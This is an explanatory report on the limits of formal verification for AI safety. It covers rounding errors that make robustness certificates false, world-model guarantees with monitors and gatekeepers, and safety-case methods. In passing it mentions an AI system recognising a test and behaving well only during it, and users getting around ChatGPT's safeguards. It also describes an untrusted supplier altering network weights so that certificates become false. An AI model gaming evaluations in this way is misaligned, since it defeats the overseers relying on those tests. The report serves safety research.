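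Stating an assumption also lets a company know when to withdraw a claim. In the example with ten copies, a guarantee of 95 per cent requires ε to be no higher than about 0.19. If a new attack survives 30 per cent of the time after eight changes, the company can recalculate the certified figure, which is now 84 per cent. A safety case could also include an estimate of how likely such an attack is.

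The company should also say which attacks the number covers. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2026) does this for conversations with several turns by specifying a probability distribution over sequences of questions and bounding the chance of a catastrophic answer under it. For SmoothLLM, the equivalent would be to state, alongside the 99.6 per cent, the model, the types of attack and the kind of character replacement behind ε.

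## Proofs about a network that is not the one deployed

A certificate can also depend on a false assumption about the computer that runs the network. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. The rounding can differ between machines, and even between two runs on the same machine.

### Rounding and the order of addition

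Neural networks commonly use single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 is therefore halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of operations then changes the answer:

*(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0*

*(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1*

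The exact answer is 1. If a pedestrian detector calculated its confidence score from these three numbers and used a threshold of 0.448, it would report a pedestrian in the second case but not in the first.

These numbers are extreme, but the order of addition does vary in practice. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that ONNX, the standard exchange format that verifiers read, does not specify the order. Parallel processors split a long sum into parts, and the software that runs a network may choose between several algorithms for the same layer. *TAO* (2025) adds that task scheduling on a processor can change the result.

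Rounding can break a property that is true of the exact formula. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In single precision, its output falls from 0.9375 when x is 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is 15.000003.

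### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give, at the deployment's precision and in any order of operations it may use.

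They prove that the first does not imply the second for interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways of making a verifier theoretically sound. Interval analysis replaces each number with a range. After every operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact answer always stays inside. Suppose the deployed detector adds the three numbers in the order that gives 0. The verifier's range depends on how it does the same sum:

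| How the verifier adds the numbers | Range | Contains the exact answer, 1? | Contains the deployed answer, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision, same order as the detector | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Single precision, subtracting first | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |
| Double precision, either order | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |

All three ranges are theoretically sound, but only the first is practically sound for this detector. When the verifier uses the same order and precision as the deployed network, the range must contain the deployed answer, because ordinary rounding never goes below the result of rounding down or above the result of rounding up. This argument fails when the order differs, because the verifier then rounds different intermediate results. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, narrows the range enough to exclude the deployed answer.

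If the order can vary, the bounds have to cover every order. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs, but more than 34 million ways to add ten, and a neuron may have thousands of inputs. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness. A standard formula gives a single bound on the rounding error for every order, but it can be very loose. For the three numbers, it allows an error of about 4 in either direction, so the score could be anywhere from −3 to 5. That range contains both answers, so the bound doesn't show whether the detector reports a pedestrian.

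Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verifiers on networks built so that their behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier gave a false certificate for at least one of these networks, so none of the verifiers was practically sound. One false certificate is enough to rule out practical soundness, so the tests do not measure how often certificates for other networks are false.

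### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

Rounding in the verifier's own calculations is a separate source of error, which Katz and colleagues tried to correct for. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks for which rounding made a leading verifier's result differ radically from the network's actual robustness.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates without building special networks. They trained two image classifiers to be robust and took 32 test images for each. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched within the certified radius for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated the search for five ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Successes ranged from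 8 to 32 of the 64 images depending on the method, with the most for a fast algorithm that has larger rounding errors.

A verifier can avoid its own rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that does this and whose code is formally verified, and found that it still issued false certificates because the networks it certified round their calculations when they run.

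### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Murray's false certificates for ordinary networks all had tiny radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The three networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and researchers normally certify them at ℓ2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. At these radii, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no image that the network classified differently.

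The search could have missed some false certificates, but probably few. A certificate is false only if rounding errors exceed the margin by which the image passed the check, and most test images pass by a wide margin. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images with almost no margin. When they ran a more conservative verifier, it certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed versions.

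For a detector that a car maker trained itself and runs in single precision, rounding is therefore a much smaller concern than pedestrians who fall outside every certified region. Lower precision increases the risk. When Murray ran the same networks in a 16-bit format, the false certificates had radii of up to 0.009, which is still well below the normal radii but thousands of times larger than in single precision.

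The risk is also greater if the car maker buys its detector from a supplier it doesn't trust. Murray altered the weights of the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the normal radius were now false. For the clothing and photograph classifiers, at least 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. The exact-arithmetic certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because its calculations do not include rounding.

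### Certificates that include rounding error

An ordinary Lipschitz certificate limits how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds separate allowances for rounding. An image x has a certificate of radius ε if, for every competing label:

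*computed gap at x > L × ε + E₁ + E₂*

The gap is the difference between the winning score and the competing score, and the Lipschitz bound L limits how fast the exact gap can change. E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ is the largest anywhere within the radius. The proof needs both because L doesn't account for rounding. It goes from the computed gap at x to the exact gap at x, then to the exact gap at the altered image, and finally to the computed gap at that image.

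For example, the detector scored a photograph 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "no pedestrian", so the gap is 0.5, and L for the gap is √2. At a radius of 0.3, L × ε is 0.424, so the certificate holds only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.076.

Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. The input has no rounding error. Each layer may amplify the error from the previous layer, by roughly as much as it can stretch its input, and then adds some of its own. The bounds hold regardless of the order in which numbers are added, and the method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

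The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it usually certified nearly as many images as before. The table gives certified accuracy when the certifier ignores rounding, when it allows for worst-case rounding, and when it reduces the allowances by measuring how far the network's results differ from those of a double-precision run.

| Test data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst case | With measurements |
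|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 is the exception, although its network has the same design as the one for EMNIST-ByClass. The rounding allowances grow with the overall size of the input, and CIFAR-10's photographs have many more brightness values than EMNIST-ByClass's characters. The certified radius is also smaller for CIFAR-10, which makes the allowances larger relative to L × ε. On average, the allowances slightly exceed L × ε for CIFAR-10 but are only 8 per cent of it for EMNIST-ByClass.

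Murray's certifier takes a few milliseconds to certify an image on a laptop. In single precision, it kept at least 76.6 per cent of the certified accuracy it had without rounding on each of the five image sets. ERAN, an older verifier that can also account for rounding, kept between 1.3 and 70 per cent on four of the five, even in a version that underestimated the rounding errors.

Murray's certifier, however, certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the allowances became too large. The certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks, and the theory does not cover software that merges operations or uses special hardware routines. Murray ran the networks with a plain step-by-step program instead of the standard library TensorFlow, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory does not account for.

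### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another solution is to change the deployed network to use fixed-point arithmetic, so that the order of addition no longer matters. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of some unit, such as 1/256, so addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available range.

The verifier still has to model what happens when a total is outside the range the hardware can store. Suppose a chip stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and caps anything larger at 127. Then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100, so the result again depends on the order of operations.

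*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a network with a fixed number of bits is NP-complete when the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear. The problem is also NP-complete for exact arithmetic, so modelling the rounding does not move it to a harder complexity class. But Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different verification methods from those in the leading tools. Converting a trained network to fixed-point numbers, a form of quantization, also changes its behaviour, so a car maker that deploys the converted network has to verify that version.

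### Making the deployment environment part of the claim

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which ways of running a network their results cover. A car maker could likewise limit its claim about a detector to one version of the software running on one type of chip.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so it might violate a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore also published results that allowed a small tolerance. But the tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a violation of the looser version.

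Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. An input had to meet the precondition exactly. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the versions makes borderline results reproducible, but that these results still depend on the software.

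Even when the environment is fixed, the verifier has to model how it rounds, because a proof about exact arithmetic does not apply there. One way is to analyse the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent and a wrong one for 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

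A fixed environment also has drawbacks. *TAO* notes that forcing a network to produce identical results on different processors makes it slower and takes engineering work. According to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), researchers mostly verify networks on computers and servers instead of the embedded devices that will run them, and the existing remedies for rounding are far too inefficient for practical use. Murray's results show one remedy can be fast, but only for fairly small networks of a simple kind.

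### Other parts of the implementation gap

Rounding is one part of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the "implementation gap" between the network a verifier analyses and the program that runs. Another is the conversion to ONNX, which is largely manual and unverified. The format is also vaguely specified. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. After conversion, the software may merge layers to save time or use mathematical functions that round differently.

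Preparing the input creates another difference, which Cordeiro and colleagues treat separately as part of the "embedding gap". Software usually resizes and rescales a camera image before it reaches the network, but the proof typically starts after those steps. Suppose the car's resizing program changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image by one brightness level out of 255, compared with the verified image. A person would see no difference, but the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √3072/255 ≈ 0.22, which is outside a certified ball of radius 36/255 ≈ 0.14.

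Cordeiro and colleagues cite two measurements of how large such effects can be. In the first, repeating the same training on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9 per cent. This has little bearing on a certificate for a finished network, since each training run produces a new network. In the second, which is more relevant to the car, accuracy differed by 6 per cent across the whole process of recognising an image, including camera noise and image processing. Part of this gap is easy to close. Rescaling and many kinds of resizing are linear, so the car maker can add them to the network as extra layers and verify the result from the camera image onwards.

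## Whether a proof relative to a world model can make advanced AI safe

A proof that starts from the camera image ends at the network's output, so it doesn't establish what then happens to the pedestrian. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending proofs to the effects an AI system has on the world. They argue that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to supply such guarantees.

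### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee could be, for example, a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

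In the formal version, a policy π chooses the system's actions, and the other parts work as follows:

- The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The specification ψ gives each policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
- The verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

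For the braking car, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability allowed by m that the car hits a pedestrian in an hour of driving, and the permitted range could be below one in a million. The definition refers only to m, not to the real road. The Singapore Consensus (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, similarly describes guarantees as holding "given specified assumptions".

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

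| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
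| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much it left uncovered when it stops. But a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, because even a level 10 verifier could produce a valid proof about a level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator that nobody understands.

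### The argument and its premises

The case for the proposal rests on five premises:

1. Some AI systems will need the kind of assurance that society demands of aircraft and nuclear plants, and testing alone cannot provide it.
2. People can write a specification that rules out the harms in question.
3. People, with help from AI, can build a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification.
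4. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification relative to the model.
5. The model is accurate where the system operates, or the system detects in time that it isn't and switches to something safer.

In support of the first premise, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. These are good reasons to distrust tests, but they don't show that proofs will do better. The paper's historical example is that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Critics reply that structural engineers use their models to estimate the risk of failure and don't treat the estimates as guarantees. The example therefore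 supports explicit models more than it supports proofs.

The two sides are closer on the second premise than they might seem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very hard to write a specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world. They expect more success with whole physical systems. For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked set of rules for particular driving scenarios and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. The rules would have to require the car to drive and also to avoid collisions, since a parked car would otherwise satisfy them.

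### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics have focused on the third premise. They argue that a proof applies only to a system of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or human behaviour.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine synthesises them, with a proof that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The critics argue that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and that cell contained 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and someone would also have to measure their initial state. The critics conclude that strong guarantees will be unavailable for most of the threats that people worry about most.

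Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only replaces the problem of showing that a system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time on direct threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

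The talk also objects that a network with billions of parameters is far too large to verify. This is less of a problem for the proposal, because the verifier can check the system's outputs instead of the network. In the car, a learned planner could suggest a path for the next few seconds, and a small program called a gatekeeper could check it against the world model before the car followed it. But the gatekeeper gets the pedestrians' positions from the detector, so a path through someone the detector has missed would pass the check. A proof that relies on this check, like any proof about the whole car, therefore still needs an assumption about how often the detector fails.

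### Conservative models

Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. This is why m returns a set of distributions. If nobody can say how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, the model can allow for it, and the verifier has to prove that the car is safe either way.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 seconds and 15 metres to stop. If the model lets pedestrians move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, a person can cover 7.5 metres in that time, so the car must slow down for anyone within that distance of the road ahead. If the limit is raised to 8 metres per second to include people who sprint, the distance becomes 20 metres, and the car would crawl along any street with a busy pavement.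 If the model sets no limit, the car can meet the specification only by staying parked.

A useful guarantee needs a model that is loose enough to be true and tight enough to let the system do its job. Such a model is plausible for pedestrians, because there is a limit to how fast people can run. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer.

Defenders apply the same idea to DNA. A virus must enter human cells to infect a person, so it might be enough to check each viral protein against the proteins on the surface of those cells. That would avoid simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an easier target, a machine that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. This requires a list of pathogens and no model of the body, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing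 from the list.

The paper also explains how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, it does so in the real world with probability at least:

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

A car that updates its plan ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of an hour without a collision is 96.5 per cent, even if the proof rules out every collision in the model. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million for the hour, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion.

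Any value of ε is also hard to justify for a system that searches for plans the verifier will accept. A plan can pass because it is safe or because the world model is wrong about it. A more capable system may find more plans that pass because of model errors, so an error rate measured on ordinary plans could be far too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues' broadest defence is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This answers Hatfield-Dodds well if people can understand the model, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

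It also argues that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI only needs to predict the results of the plan it carries out. A model that supports a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might propose, and people have to be able to audit it.

### Checking the model while the system runs

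The fifth premise allows for a model that is sometimes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares what the system observes with what the model predicts. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. A car on a motorway can't just switch itself off, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop.

This can also make the proof easier. In one design, the monitor checks before each step that the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop afterwards, and if not, it hands over control. The proof then has to cover only a few steps ahead, not the main controller's behavior over a whole journey.

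Claiming a guarantee is consistent with planning for a monitor, despite what some critics think, if the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But the backup operates in exactly the situations where the main model has failed, so it needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions.

A monitor may also act too late. Suppose the car's model limits pedestrians to 3 metres per second, and someone 9 metres from the road starts running towards it at 6 metres per second. Even if the monitor detected the error at once and ordered a stop, the car would still be moving at 5 metres per second when the runner reached the road 1.5 seconds later. If the detector never reported the runner, the monitor would have nothing to compare with the model. Some actions, such as releasing a pathogen, leave no safe state to return to.

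### Narrower targets

The world model can be much smaller if the system is a piece of software. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI that translates programs from one language to another, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security holes. The world model here consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The description of what an attacker can do is a threat model, so building this world model includes the work that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

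The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much such proofs can establish. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on its verification, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, a family of processors. The proofs show that seL4 keeps the programs running on it isolated, so that an attack on an unimportant program can't spread to a critical one. They cover the code itself and depend on a published list of assumptions. Some assumptions of this kind have failed in other systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

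Verified software has also withstood attack in practice. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, which produced verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. This is evidence that it was secure, but it doesn't show that the helicopter would fly safely in bad weather. Showing that would require a model of the weather.

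### What happened to ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop such guarantees.

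The programme has since narrowed its applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The money went into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

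Building a world model outside software can take a lot of work. In one of the earlier projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems based on these models. ARIA does not report a quantitative guarantee for any of these systems in operation.

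ARIA said it changed direction because the pace of AI progress had refuted its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The change therefore doesn't show that physical systems are impossible to model. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The approach also depends on the political premise that developers will use gatekeepers, since a gatekeeper protects people only from the systems put behind it.

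### What cheap proofs change

The fourth premise, that a verifier can find the proof, looks much more plausible than it once did. According to Ammann's article, the original seL4 verification took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI can now do some of this work. The article notes that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing computer-checked proofs.

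AI is also getting better at proofs about software. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44 and 27 per cent in two others. Fonseca writes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

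The objection that proofs take too much labour is therefore much weaker now, at least for mathematics and ordinary software, but the objections to the world model remain. An Olympiad problem is purely mathematical, so its proof needs no assumptions about pedestrians, viruses or hardware. A proof that a car is safe would still depend on assumptions about how fast people run, even if it took little labour to produce.

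Specifications also remain a problem. Ammann reports that a team used AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in the language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too. Ammann says that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still hard. The programme thesis predicts that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit them carefully. The programme's director and Hatfield-Dodds agree that this is where the difficulty lies.

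Proofs that take little work to produce can help with the audit. An engineer could raise the limit on pedestrians' speed from 3 to 5 metres per second, run the proof again and see whether the car still passes. Repeating this for every assumption would once have taken years of expert work. The engineer would learn from the results which assumptions matter, how much margin each one has, and therefore what to measure on real streets.

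AI can also draft the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write it as a program that people can read, but expect making its predictions accurate to be a major challenge. Accuracy takes observation and experiment, which can remain difficult even if proofs become easy to produce.

### What the two sides still dispute

Hatfield-Dodds and Dalrymple and colleagues all want formal verification to be one method among several, but they disagree about how many dangerous situations have a model that is both true and tight enough to be useful. Supporters point to power grids, supply chains and laboratory equipment, where scientists already understand the main processes, while critics point to persuasion and other dangers that depend on how individual people think. Some supporters accept that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

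Supporters and critics also disagree about whether people would accept AI that is restricted to what a verifier can check. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform software with explicit rules at the tasks machine learning does best, so some unverified systems would still have to be made safe by other means. Hatfield-Dodds also warns in the talk that a tool which only answers questions can easily become an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have a robot carry out each answer. Supporters reply that proofs could still protect the infrastructure such an agent might attack. This protection wouldn't require every developer to use a gatekeeper, but it would make an attack harder without making the agent itself safe.

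A working system outside software would do more to settle this question than further argument. Its developers would have to publish the world model, show that the system does something useful under it, and record how often the monitor detected an error in the model. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model is easiest to write.

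## How a safety case can show which assumptions carry the argument

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models partly because these models make a proof's assumptions explicit. But people can still overlook an explicit assumption, or fail to see how much of the proof depends on it. Engineers in other dangerous industries address this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

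Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system.

A proof can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. For the braking car, the argument has to lead from "the verifier accepted this formula" to "this car is safe enough for these streets". Many of the important assumptions in that argument are ones the verifier cannot check.

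### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the notation's definition, most recently in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

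The diagram starts with the main claim and works down to the evidence through more and more detailed claims. It has six basic elements:

| Element | What it records | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car is safe enough for pedestrians on the approved streets |
| Strategy | How lower goals support a higher one | Prove a limit on the risk in the world model, then examine each assumption |
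| Solution | A reference to evidence | The verifier's output |
| Context | The setting, or the meaning of a term | The approved streets have a speed limit of 36 kilometres per hour |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the maker measures risk per hour of driving |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on without supporting it | No pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second |

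Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the argument. "SupportedBy" arrows run from a goal down to the strategies, goals and solutions beneath it. "InContextOf" arrows attach contexts, justifications and assumptions to the goal or strategy that needs them, so a reader can see which part of the argument each assumption affects.

Astah's manual *Model Elements in GSN* defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An engineer who has evidence for an assumption can restate it as a goal and attach the evidence as a solution. SCSC explains how to convert GSN diagrams into a standard format for exchanging safety arguments between tools, in which an assumption becomes a claim marked "assumed" and a justification becomes a claim marked "axiomatic".

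Recording a condition as context rather than as an assumption can hide a weakness. Suppose the car maker records "pedestrians walk" as context. The case then does not cover streets where someone runs, so a collision with a runner would not contradict it. This narrows the claim, just as an engineer might narrow a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs. If the maker instead records "no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second" as an assumption, reviewers can see that it might be false on the approved streets and ask for evidence.

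### Load-bearing assumptions

The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from planning. Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) calls an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change the plan significantly, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.

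Planners look for assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. For each one, they choose signposts, events that would warn them the assumption is failing. They also take shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. For an assumption about the car's brakes, the signpost might be a longer stopping distance, the shaping action might be regular maintenance, and the hedging action might be a second brake.

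The car maker can test an assumption in a proof by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If the maker deletes the limit on pedestrians' speed, the verifier can return a run in which someone sprints into the road and the car cannot stop in time, which shows that the proof depends on the limit. If the verifier only runs out of time, the maker still doesn't know whether the proof needs the limit. Proof cores automate much of this testing, but the maker also has to remove assumptions in groups, as with the main and backup brakes.

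The same test applies to the rest of the safety case. The proof does not include the assumption that the car runs the program the verifier analysed, so deleting that assumption cannot make the proof fail. But without it, the proof shows nothing about the car. To find such assumptions, someone has to go through each step between the proof and the main claim and ask what would make it fail.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

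A defeater is a stated reason why a step in a safety case might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support it. Suppose the maker claims that the detector reports nearly every pedestrian, and the evidence is a set of test photographs. A recording of the detector missing several people in one street would rebut the claim. Learning that all the photographs were taken at noon would undercut the claim without showing that it is false, since the detector might still work well at dusk.

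A vacuity report on the braking rule is an undercutting defeater, because the proof is still correct but no longer gives a reason to believe that the car brakes for people.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for writing safety cases that centers on defeaters. They restrict arguments to five kinds of step, each with conditions that the engineer must check. For example, an engineer who splits a claim about all pedestrians into one about daytime and another about night has to show that the two cover every case, since dusk might belong to neither.

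They also want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The argument "The detector passed 10,000 tests, so it works on our streets" is not deductive, but it becomes so if the engineer adds the premise "a detector that passes these tests works on our streets". The extra premise adds no evidence, but it gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes using a reasoning engine to analyse such cases, which could extend the removal test beyond the proof, though only to assumptions that someone has written down.

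Bloomfield and Rushby require an active search for defeaters. The engineer should keep searching until no remaining doubt could credibly overturn the conclusion, and should record each defeater with its answer. The record lets a later reviewer check whether an answer still holds after the system changes.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to other researchers' draft safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The draft claimed that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and it listed a defeater against the evidence for that claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must refute the defeater, reduce its effect or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The draft did not specify which. If the doubt is serious and the developer cannot remove or reduce it, the case does not support its main claim.

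### Whether confidence can be a number

Researchers disagree about whether a number can express how confident a regulator should be in a whole safety case. One proposal counts defeaters. If engineers have listed ten and resolved nine, the score is 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method does not define how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater. The method also treats all defeaters alike, so an engineer could add 90 trivial ones, resolve them all and raise the score to 99|100, even if the one left unresolved is that the detector cannot see people at dusk.

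Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They use subjective probabilities to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, but they consider the argument for safety, the defeaters against it and the remaining doubts separately. They do not give a threshold for accepting a case, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that practitioners must propose their own for each system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the calculation of confidence as a research topic. In many situations, its templates have engineers deal with defeaters until none is a significant source of doubt, and then describe their confidence as "adequate".

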